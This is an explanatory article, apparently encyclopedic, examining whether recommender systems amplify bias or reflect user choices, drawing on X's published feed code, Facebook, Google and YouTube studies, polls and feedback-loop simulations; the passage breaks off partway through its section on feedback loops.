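# Do recommender systems amplify existing bias or reflect what users want?

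## How a recommender chooses, and what amplifying and reflecting mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders pick the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in most social media feeds, the songs on Spotify's personal playlists, the products Amazon suggests and the vacancies a job site shows an applicant. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made them central only in the 2010s. Recommenders exist because a large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, and they do much to determine which songs people hear and whose posts they read.

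Platforms often say their recommendations reflect users' tastes. Critics reply that recommenders increase biases already present in people or in the data about them. The two sides often argue about different things, because "bias" and "amplify" each have several meanings and a feed can become skewed at several points between the pool of available items and the screen.

### How a feed comes together

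X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code for its For You feed, so its recommender is unusually easy to follow. The documentation for the May 2026 release describes the stages in order (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the software fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidates, which are posts that might go into the feed. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and the rest come from a search of the whole platform. For that search, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another converts every post into a list of the same length, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by authors the user has blocked or muted.

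Prediction comes next. A transformer (the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots) estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author and so on. The list includes hostile responses such as muting the author or reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that X has chosen and adds up the results:

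score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. Finally, it removes spam and gore and inserts ads. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 version of the code, reports that each request starts with a few thousand candidate posts, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 appear on the screen.

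The platform logs what the user does with those 35 posts. It uses this log as the user's history for the next request, and engineers train later versions of the model on it. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 180 papers, describes this cycle as a feedback loop in which users generate data, the data trains a model, and the model's recommendations affect what users do next.

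Other large platforms work in much the same way. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the core algorithms of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter all predict engagement and rank content by it. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Ranking matters even in a feed that leaves nothing out, because few people reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

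### Predicting one person from others

The prediction step is based on collaborative filtering, which Amazon was already using in the 1990s. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's response from the responses of people who have behaved similarly. In the invented example below, 1 means that the user watched the video to the end, 0 means that the user saw it offered but skipped it, and a dash means that the system never offered it.

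| | Stand-up clip | Cat video | Physics lecture | History documentary | Comic science show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Chloe | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | – | 0 | – | – |

Dev has responded to two videos, agreeing with Ana and Ben on both and disagreeing with Chloe on both. The simplest way to predict Dev's response to another video is to average Ana's and Ben's responses. Both watched the cat video, so its predicted score for Dev is 1. The history documentary gets 0, based only on Ben's response, and the comic science show gets 1, based only on Ana's. The calculation doesn't use the content of the videos.

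In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The top entrants all used a more powerful method called matrix factorisation, which searches for a set of hidden attributes that would roughly reproduce the table. Two attributes are enough in our example. Some of the videos are funny, some are informative, and the comic science show is both; Ana, Ben and Dev like funny videos and Chloe likes informative ones. The software can find this pattern without the labels "funny" and "informative". Real tables have millions of users, hundreds or thousands of attributes, and dashes in nearly every cell. Newer systems use other techniques but still rely mainly on data about users' behaviour.

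The predictions are not very good for individual posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan attributes this to individual people being hard to predict, and says the same methods are accurate in the aggregate. A claim that a feed mirrors its user therefore has to be about proportions over many recommendations, since it could hardly be true of single posts.

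### Where bias can get in

Some bias is present in the catalogue before a recommender runs. If men wrote 70% of the books in a catalogue, a program that picked titles at random would recommend books by men about 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite research in which book recommenders favoured male authors. Such a result shows that a recommender amplified the catalogue's imbalance only if men's share of the recommendations exceeds their share of the catalogue. If the two shares match, the recommender reproduced the existing imbalance.

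Users' own choices also make the log uneven, in ways that are hard to tell apart from taste. The same survey describes an experiment by Benjamin Marlin and colleagues, who asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the answers with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People mostly picked what they liked, and were more likely to rate things they found very good or very bad. People also shift their ratings towards those they see from others. They look mainly at the top of a list, partly because they trust whoever ordered it.

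The dash in Ben's row means that Ben never had the chance to watch the comic science show, but a log that contains only positive actions looks the same whether a user rejected an item or never saw it. Engineers often count such gaps as rejections. Doing so in the table lowers the show's score for Dev from 1 to 0.5, although nobody has turned it down. Dev becomes less likely to see the show, and the dash in Dev's row remains. Chen and colleagues call this exposure bias, where exposure means what the system showed a user, whether or not the user responded.

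The model can add its own bias. A few popular items usually account for most of the log, and a model trained on it tends to overrate popular items and underrate obscure ones. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) summarises a simulation that compared four possible causes of this bias: audiences of unequal size, the model, the position of items in the list, and the feedback loop. The two that mattered most were unequal audiences, which come from the users, and the model, which is part of the software, so the bias is unlikely to have a single cause.

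Someone also has to decide what the model should predict. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when clickbait thumbnails had become widespread, and then switched to expected watch time. It didn't choose either target by asking viewers. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers.

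Finally, the company applies its own rules to the model's scores. In the August code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, X cuts the score of a post by a quarter if the user does not follow the account. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. X can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, and a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections withholds certain posts from recommendation. But by early December, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* described a similar lift for accounts with up to 50,000 followers, and several changes to the scoring weights since August. Some of the rules work against bias, since a reserved place for small accounts takes exposure from large ones.

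Rules can also hide posts without removing them. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X has released the code affecting a post's visibility in For You, together with a tool that shows people any labels limiting their own posts. Even light restrictions may greatly reduce a post's reach. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users who reshare some of what they see. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his simulated network, but they show why the size of an intervention doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect.

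### Which bias?

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "bias" vaguely and sometimes inconsistently. Disputes about recommenders mostly concern four different things.

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. Chen and colleagues reproduce a test by Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues in which the most popular items received about 20% of all ratings but made up most of the recommendations from two standard algorithms.

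A recommender can treat groups of users unequally, as when women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than men did (an example from the same survey), or groups of creators, as with the male authors. This can happen even when sex and race are left out of the data. Some years ago, Black Netflix users complained that the service advertised films to them with pictures of minor Black characters, and Netflix answered that it does not ask anyone's race. Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that both could be right, because software can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history alone.

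Political skew means that a recommender shows people more of one side's politicians, news outlets or opinions than some stated alternative would. The remaining worry is that the range of topics, genres or viewpoints a single person sees may shrink over time.

One of these kinds of bias can occur without the others, or even increase as another decreases, so evidence about one seldom applies to another. For example, a music service that recommended the same fifty hits to everyone would have an extreme popularity bias, but a listener who had only ever played one obscure genre would hear more variety there than before.

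### Sixty per cent comedy

Suppose 60% of what a user chose in the past was comedy. A recommender that now shows this user 60% comedy reflects those choices, and researchers call its recommendations calibrated. If it shows 80%, it amplifies comedy, and if it shows 50%, it dampens comedy. More generally, a recommender amplifies a kind of item when it gives that kind more exposure than it would have under a stated baseline. The baseline is the alternative selection to which the recommender's output is compared, in this case the user's past choices. A different baseline can reverse the result. If 85% of the posts from accounts this user follows were comedy, a feed with 80% comedy would dampen comedy relative to those posts.

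A recommender can amplify a user's preference even when its predictions are correct. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a user has a 6% chance of watching any given comedy and a 4% chance of watching any given documentary. If the feed offered equal numbers of each, comedies would make up 60% of what the user watched. But sorting by score puts every comedy above every documentary, so a feed of ten places contains only comedies, and their share of what the user watches rises to 100%. This is one reason platforms add rules that spread a feed over several authors and topics.

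The percentage alone does not establish whether a departure from 60% is bad. The 50% feed might bore this user, or it might introduce a documentary series that the user comes to love.

### Shown, watched, changed

The percentages so far describe exposure. Consumption, which is what the user goes on to watch, read or buy, can be quite different. If the recommender offers 80 comedies and 20 documentaries, and the user watches 30 of the comedies and all 20 documentaries, comedy makes up 80% of exposure but 60% of consumption (30 of 50 videos). That is the same proportion as before, so the user's choices cancelled out the recommender's amplification. The opposite can also happen, when a user is offered a balanced feed and skips everything except comedy.

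Neither figure shows whether the person has changed. A changed user might, months later and on a service with no recommendations, choose more comedy than before. If the example were news instead of comedy, the user might hold different opinions or trust the other party less. People who argue about recommenders often draw conclusions about users' minds from findings about their feeds, without noticing that they haven't established either kind of change.

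Researchers can measure exposure with an audit, a systematic test of a recommender's output. Many audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts with a scripted profile or behaviour. Sock puppets have no tastes or opinions, so they cannot show what users want or whether recommendations change their views. Measuring consumption requires records of what real people did, and measuring effects on people requires surveys or experiments that compare users who had different feeds.

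Much of the public argument also assumes that either the users or the software must be responsible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives the examples "People on Twitter are too negative" and "The Twitter algorithm rewards negativity". He thinks both miss the point, because such patterns arise from the interaction between users and ranking. He adds that researchers are not close to being able to observe the whole process.

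Four views of that interaction have serious defenders. The first is that recommenders mostly reflect choices, because they give people more of what they and others like them have already picked, so a lopsided feed mainly reflects lopsided choices. The second is that feedback loops enlarge bias, because each round of recommendations influences the behaviour that trains the next, so a small initial tilt grows. The third is that engagement is a poor measure of preference, because people click on and reply to what provokes them as readily as what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users whose For You feeds favoured posts at odds with their stated values. The fourth is that the answer depends on the baseline, because the same feed can amplify a kind of post compared with one alternative and reduce it compared with another.

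## The case that recommenders reflect what users choose

In *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016), Adam Mosseri, then the vice-president in charge of Facebook's News Feed, asked users to imagine looking through thousands of stories a day and choosing the ten that mattered most to them. Those ten, he wrote, should be their News Feed. His example illustrates the view that a recommender does the sorting people would do themselves if they had the time.

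People who think recommenders reflect what users choose expect that users would find much the same material with a different ranking, or with none. They can still think some recommendations are bad.

### What the platforms say

Mosseri wrote that Facebook was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about" and that it did not favour particular sources or ideas. The feed learned from each person separately, so someone who often liked a sister's photos would find them nearer the top, and someone who hid a story would see less from whoever posted it. He acknowledged that Facebook had a commercial reason to do this, since people spend more time on a feed that interests them.

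Facebook had earlier made stronger claims of neutrality. PressThink's *Facebook backs off on the View from Nowhere* (2016), by the media critic Jay Rosen, quotes the company denying in 2014 that it wanted editorial judgement over the feed, and telling users in 2015 that "you control NewsFeed by what you tell us that you're interested in". Rosen welcomed Mosseri's document as a start on admitting to priorities. The document did set one priority by putting posts from friends and family first for everybody. It appeared weeks after a news report had alleged liberal bias in Trending Topics, another Facebook feature. According to Fortune's *Facebook Offers a Rare Peek at How It Ranks Content* (2016), Mosseri said that people design and build the News Feed and that their values affect how they do it. This leaves a fairly narrow claim of neutrality, which is that Facebook did not take sides between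 viewpoints, although it did decide which kinds of post should rank highly.

Five years later, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made the broader argument that users and software produce the feed together. In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango* (2021), he objected to books and films that portray people as powerless victims of manipulative machines. He warned against "the false comfort that we have simply been manipulated by machines" (City AM, *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*). He conceded that Facebook had explained its algorithms too little and that users should have more control, and the same day the company let them switch to a feed with the newest posts first. A critic at Tech Policy Press replied that Clegg's "empowered user" is a myth because the idea assumes that everyone decides rationally. Clegg still held his view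 in September 2025, when he told an Intelligence Squared audience that the charges against social media algorithms were overblown.

Companies also cite usage figures. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other platforms have repeatedly responded to calls for unranked feeds by saying that users claim to prefer them, but engagement always falls when they get them. YouTube wrote in 2021 that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, get most of their views from other platforms that link to YouTube. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, compared this claim with people's browsing records.

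### Why behaviour should count

The appeal to usage figures depends on the economic idea of revealed preference, a preference inferred from what a person does. Suppose a woman tells a survey that she wants more documentaries and then watches stand-up most evenings. Defenders of recommenders give more weight to what she watches, because she gives up her evenings to watch it, while a survey answer commits her to nothing. She could also have searched for a documentary, unfollowed the comedians or closed the app. If engineers filled her feed with documentaries anyway, they would be replacing her judgement with theirs, and it isn't obvious what would entitle them to do so.

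One experiment on X partly fits this argument. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement, as expected if ranking finds posts they prefer. But it also shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, which a feed that only matched existing tastes would not do. The argument also assumes that engagement is a fair measure of what people want, which critics of engagement deny.

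For partisan and extreme material, the argument is about supply and demand. Some people already want such material, other people make it, and a video-hosting site connects them whether or not it recommends anything. Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips described right-wing YouTube this way in 2020. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, mention their account while urging researchers to study real viewers, because most audits of YouTube's recommendations had ignored users' personal histories.

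The demand account makes testable predictions. People who watch extreme videos should already have held matching views, and should often reach those videos from outside the platform. What people click should be more one-sided than what the recommender shows them. And if one source closes, its audience should find another. Some evidence supports this last prediction. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) cites research on the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social media site. The research found that the shutdown had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall, because they replaced Parler's content with content from elsewhere on the web.

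### What people see and what they click

In the largest comparison of the effects of ranking and user choice, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who gave a political leaning in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They trained a classifier to separate hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport, entertainment and travel. They kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 of these users had shared, and scored each link by the average leaning of the users who shared it. Stories from Fox News averaged +0.80 (conservative) and stories from the Huffington Post −0.65 (liberal). They called a story "cross-cutting" for a user if it aligned with the other political side.

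The researchers used Facebook's logs to follow these stories through three stages. Friends shared hard news 3.8 billion times, links appeared on users' screens 903 million times, and users clicked 59 million times.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of hard news if it came from random users | about 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of hard news from friends | 24% | 35% |
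| Further reduction from ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction from users' clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows give relative reductions. Ranking made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than a congenial one to be shown to a liberal, which would lower the cross-cutting share from 24% to between 22% and 23%. The click figures account for people clicking less on links further down the feed.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. That is clearly true of the conservatives in their data. Among liberals, however, ranking reduced exposure slightly more than users' choices about what to click did, and both effects were small compared with the effect of having mostly liberal friends.

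Whether friendship counts as the user's choice therefore matters. People do choose their friends, and the researchers note that Facebook friendships largely come from school, family and work. But Facebook also suggests people to befriend, and a friendship is less likely to continue if the feed hides that person's posts. The researchers took the network as it stood, so they counted any earlier influence Facebook had on it as the users' choice. Conversely, some of the ranking's effect came from users' earlier choices, because the ranking partly depended on which sites they had clicked on before.

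The sample was also unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) reports that only 25% of active adult users in the United States gave an identifiable leaning. Men (31%) were more likely to do so than women (22%), and frequent users were more likely to do so than others. The researchers warned against using the data to make estimates about the American public as a whole. Their preliminary analysis found that people with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so typical users probably saw a more mixed feed than the headline figures suggest. It is unknown whether ranking or choice mattered more for them. Facebook employed and funded the researchers, who wrote that it had placed no restrictions on the design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review.

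University researchers have since found a similar pattern on Google Search, without relying on Google for data. Robertson, Green and colleagues recruited volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 US elections for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). A browser extension saved the results pages Google showed them, and other records captured which results they followed and which sites they visited overall. The published analysis included 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

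The researchers scored news sites from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared. They then measured the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News people followed from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

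In 2018, strong partisans were 1.7 times as far apart in the links they followed as in the results Google showed them, and in 2020 they were 2.6 times as far apart. Differences in people's search terms and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in the results. In 2020, 7% of participants made 90% of the visits from search results to unreliable news sites.

A search engine is a favourable case for the demand account, though, because it responds to words the user has typed. A social media feed or a home page chooses material that nobody asked for, so the software has more room to influence what people see. Some of the partisanship behind the largest gap may also have come from another company's recommender, because "all news they visited online" includes articles that people reached through Facebook, Twitter and other ranked feeds. The study covered only desktop computers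 and the first page of results.

### Who watches extreme videos

The fear that YouTube radicalises its users assumes that they follow recommendations from ordinary videos to gradually more extreme ones, down a "rabbit hole". Chen, Nyhan and colleagues looked for this pattern among 1,181 Americans who, in the second half of 2020, installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used lists by academics, journalists and monitoring groups to identify 290 extremist channels, such as the white supremacist David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones. The alternative category is broad, and its most prominent channel was Joe Rogan's.

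Only 15% of participants saw any video from an alternative channel, and only 6% saw any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the viewing was certainly concentrated. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of all views of extremist videos. For alternative channels the figure was 93%.

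The viewers also differed from other people in attitudes that many of them had reported two years earlier. A 2018 survey had measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, using statements such as the claim that women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The researchers' model predicts that a person with the lowest score would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative channels a week, and a person with the highest score 383 minutes.

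The evidence on how people reached these videos is more mixed. About half of views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, which roughly agrees with the company's statement. But 42% of views of mainstream news videos did too, so outside links are only somewhat more important for alternative and extremist channels than for mainstream news.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues counted a visit as a rabbit hole if the viewer followed a recommendation from a less extreme kind of channel to a video on an alternative or extremist channel, and was not subscribed to any channel of that kind. Such visits made up 0.01% of the total, and 3% of participants made at least one. Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

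A small percentage of YouTube's audience can still be many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put the American audience at more than 250 million, and 3% of that is 7.5 million people over about five months. This extrapolation is crude because the sample was not fully representative and the extension did not cover phones, but Chen, Nyhan and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

A harder problem is that the study treats a subscription as a sign of demand. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, before the study began, and some people may have subscribed because the older system had recommended those channels to them. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the older recommendations could also have influenced the attitudes measured in 2018. YouTube said its changes cut watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50%, and later by 70%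 for channels that viewers did not subscribe to. Nobody outside the company had checked those figures against behavioural data when Chen, Nyhan and colleagues wrote. If the figures are right, they weaken the case that demand alone explains what people watch, because the older ranking must have been bringing a good deal of this material to people who had not subscribed to it.

### What the bots would have watched

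Browsing records cannot show what the same people would have watched if they had chosen differently or left the choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed an experiment to make part of that comparison. They selected 125 real histories, each of 120 YouTube videos, from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans in a Nielsen panel. In 32 of the histories, the person had watched almost entirely centrist news. The other 93 included substantial far-right viewing. The researchers deliberately oversampled this second group because only about 1% of all the histories were of that kind.

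For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. Then their paths separated:

- The control bot continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
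- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the first 15 videos on the home page.

The three bots that followed recommendations are the "counterfactual bots" of the title. They stand in for a viewer who has the same past but stops choosing and takes whatever YouTube offers. The researchers then subtracted one path from the other:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

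Under all three rules, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up less far to the right, on average, than the real person. If YouTube were pushing people towards the far right, the bots would have ended up further right. The gap also grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video in the first half of the history, on a scale where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. For centrist histories, the four bots hardly differed. A further experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

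The team also tested how quickly recommendations respond when a person's habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the home page took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

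The researchers conclude that viewing on YouTube has mostly reflected individual preferences, at least since 2019, and that recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. They acknowledge that the histories came only from desktop computers, that the scores applied to whole channels rather than single videos, and that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Their definition of preference raises a more basic objection. The real person's 60 videos include some that YouTube had recommended, and years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped the person's tastes. In the subtraction, they count all of this as preference, even though they accept in the paper's introduction that preferences and platform design influence each other.

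The counterfactual bots also choose videos differently from the people whose histories they share. Suppose one video in a sidebar of 30 is far-right, and the real viewer picks it every time. A bot choosing at random would see mostly moderate videos, so the recommender would appear to have a moderating effect even though the sidebar had supplied every far-right video the person watched. The results are good evidence that YouTube was not pushing passive viewers further right than they would have gone on their own, but much weaker evidence that recommendations play no part when viewers actively look for far-right videos.

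The experiment supports the claim that users' choices are behind most extreme viewing on YouTube. But if the recommendations were more moderate than the viewers, they dampened the viewers' preferences rather than mirroring them. A feed that reflected those users' choices exactly would have recommended extreme videos more often.

The findings also don't necessarily apply to other platforms. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit in which bots' feeds leaned Republican. The researchers tested whether the videos' engagement figures could explain the lean.

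### Do people want ranked feeds?

Pollsters can directly test the platforms' claim that users want algorithmic feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

People who would not choose ranking don't necessarily object to it. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, an earlier survey, asked people to rate each system separately. Of those asked, 76% called chronological display a very or somewhat good idea, and 48% said the same of an algorithm that considers their interests and behaviour. Only 35% liked the idea of posts selected by an editorial team or a trusted user.

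These polls are evidence against the claim that most people want ranked feeds. They are weaker evidence against the argument from revealed preference, since its defenders expect people's stated preferences to differ from their behavior. Polls also count each person equally, while total engagement depends on hours of use. A minority who like ranking and spend all evening on an app can affect total engagement more than a majority who prefer the newest posts first and use it for ten minutes. Engagement could therefore fall when a company turns ranking off, as Meta says it does, even if most users were happier.

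It is uncertain why heavy users prefer ranked feeds. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on what appears to be the same YouGov poll, suggests that they adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It is just as possible that people who already like ranked feeds spend more time on them. If users did adapt, the recommender helped create the preference it now satisfies, but a single poll cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Age may also matter, because Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly linked to preferring chronological order.

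Australia may soon provide behavioural evidence of whether users want ranked feeds. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the country's parliament passed online safety laws in November that include an algorithm feature. According to Hutchinson, the government planned to make ranking opt-in. Chanel Contos, whose group Teach Us Consent campaigned for the change, says it returns autonomy to individuals, much the same value that Mosseri and Clegg invoked in defence of ranking. The number of Australians who turn ranking on would be a revealed preference. It would probably understate the appeal of ranking, since many people never change a default setting, just as today's figures probably overstate it where ranking is the default.

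## The case that feedback loops enlarge existing bias

A recommender learns from choices that people made among items it had already selected for them. Supporters of the feedback-loop view accept that users make real choices, but argue that repeated training can turn a small difference in taste, or an accident of early popularity, into a much larger difference in exposure.

### From 50% to 98% in ten rounds

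Suppose a platform carries two kinds of video, comedies and documentaries. Users click 60% of the comedies they see and 40% of the documentaries, and these rates never change. In the first round, the platform shows equal numbers of each. In every later round, it shows each kind in proportion to the clicks that kind received in the previous round.

In a hypothetical first round, a feed shows 50 comedies, which get 30 clicks, and 50 documentaries, which get 20. Comedy has 60% of the clicks, so it gets 60% of the next round's exposure. In that round, 60 comedies get 36 clicks and 40 documentaries get 16, which raises comedy's share of clicks to 36 out of 52, or 69%. The feed shifts further toward comedy even though users click on each genre at the same rate as before.

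If s is comedy's current share of exposure, its next share is

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

The pattern is easier to see in the odds, meaning comedy's exposure divided by documentary's. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of comedy to documentary | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 57.7 |
| Comedy's share of exposure | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 98% |

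When the platform offered both kinds equally, comedy drew 60% of the clicks. Measured against that baseline, the feed reflects users' taste after one round and amplifies comedy from then on. Once comedy has 98% of the exposure, it receives 99% of the clicks. An analyst with only the latest log might then conclude that hardly anyone wants documentaries, even though users would still click four in every ten documentaries they were shown.

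The effect on users depends on whether they share a feedback loop. If everyone gets the same feed, viewers who prefer documentaries end up seeing almost only comedy. If each user has a separate loop, comedy fans drift towards seeing only comedy and documentary fans towards seeing only documentaries. Researchers therefore associate feedback loops both with audiences that become more alike and with individual feeds that become narrower. A shared feed also shows less and less of whatever most people skip, including extreme material that appeals to only a few.

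### When the share does not run away

The result depends on the platform counting raw clicks. If it divided clicks by the number of times it showed each kind, comedy's rate would be 30/50 in the first round and 36/60 in the second, both 60%. A feed that allotted exposure in proportion to these rates would stay at 60% comedy indefinitely. Statistical corrections for exposure build on this idea, but they don't help if the platform then sorts by score, because sorting fills the feed with comedy even without a loop.

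Random exploration also stops comedy's runaway growth. If the platform reserves 10% of places for exploration and splits them evenly between the two kinds, comedy's share levels off at about 87%. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes "bandit" algorithms, which explore more selectively by trying items whose appeal is still uncertain. People also find things through search and browsing, which can weaken a loop. But according to the primer, each of these routes adds bias, and several routes can reinforce one another's popularity bias.

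Using a longer click history only slows the process. If the platform counted all clicks since the start, comedy would reach 76% after ten rounds instead of 98%, and would keep rising.

The loop also does not enlarge every initial imbalance. If users liked the two kinds equally, a kind that began with 70% of the exposure would keep that share. If comedy began with only 10%, it would overtake documentaries after six rounds, so the loop would first correct the platform's mistake and then give comedy too much exposure. But a kind that starts with no exposure gets no clicks and never recovers, even if users would have liked it.

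Ordinary testing may miss the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that adding feedback on recommended items to the test data builds the bias into the evaluation too. In the review's example, a model whose only prediction was comedy would be correct for 99% of the latest clicks.

### Fixed tastes, converging behaviour

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes differed but never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one based on its appeal and its place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place counted for about a sixth as much as an equally appealing item at the top.

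The researchers compared a recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, with one retrained in each of 90 rounds. They tried four standard methods: a popularity list, content matching, recommendations based on friends' choices, and matrix factorisation. They also ran a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes exactly.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes overlap somewhat even with ideal recommendations, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond that as excess homogenisation.

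When the recommender was trained only once, the excess similarity between users was mild and soon faded. With repeated training, it kept growing under all four standard methods, but users did not like their choices correspondingly more. Users whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's generally lost the most compared with ideal recommendations. Matrix factorisation and content matching made users alike about equally, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. Homogenisation and popularity bias are therefore partly separate problems.

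The simulation gives good reason to think that careless retraining can make people's behaviour more alike than their tastes warrant. But its baseline is an ideal recommender, which is a demanding standard, so users might still be better off than with no recommendations. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for earlier recommendations both reduced homogenisation and increased users' benefit. This suggests that the damage came from how the system learned and that personalisation doesn't make it unavoidable.

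*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender, produced a list of recommendations for every user, simulated which film the user would pick, invented a rating for it and added the result to the data. They repeated this with three algorithms. One relied on similar users, one was a form of matrix factorisation, and one recommended the most popular films a user had not yet seen.

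The average popularity of the recommendations rose with all three algorithms. It rose fastest with matrix factorisation, which also came to recommend a much smaller part of the catalogue. The researchers explain the rise with some short algebra. Suppose a log holds 1,000 ratings of films whose average popularity is 100, and users add ten recommended films whose average popularity is 150. The log's average rises to about 100.5, so the next model learns from slightly more popular films. The researchers assume that recommendations are always more popular on average than the films in the log, so their argument explains how an existing popularity bias grows but not where it came from.

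Mansoury and colleagues also tracked the mix of genres in each user's profile. Men supplied about three quarters of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, women's profiles moved towards the average of the original, mostly male population, while men's moved slightly away from it. The difference between the two groups shrank sharply, and individual women's profiles moved further from their starting points than men's.

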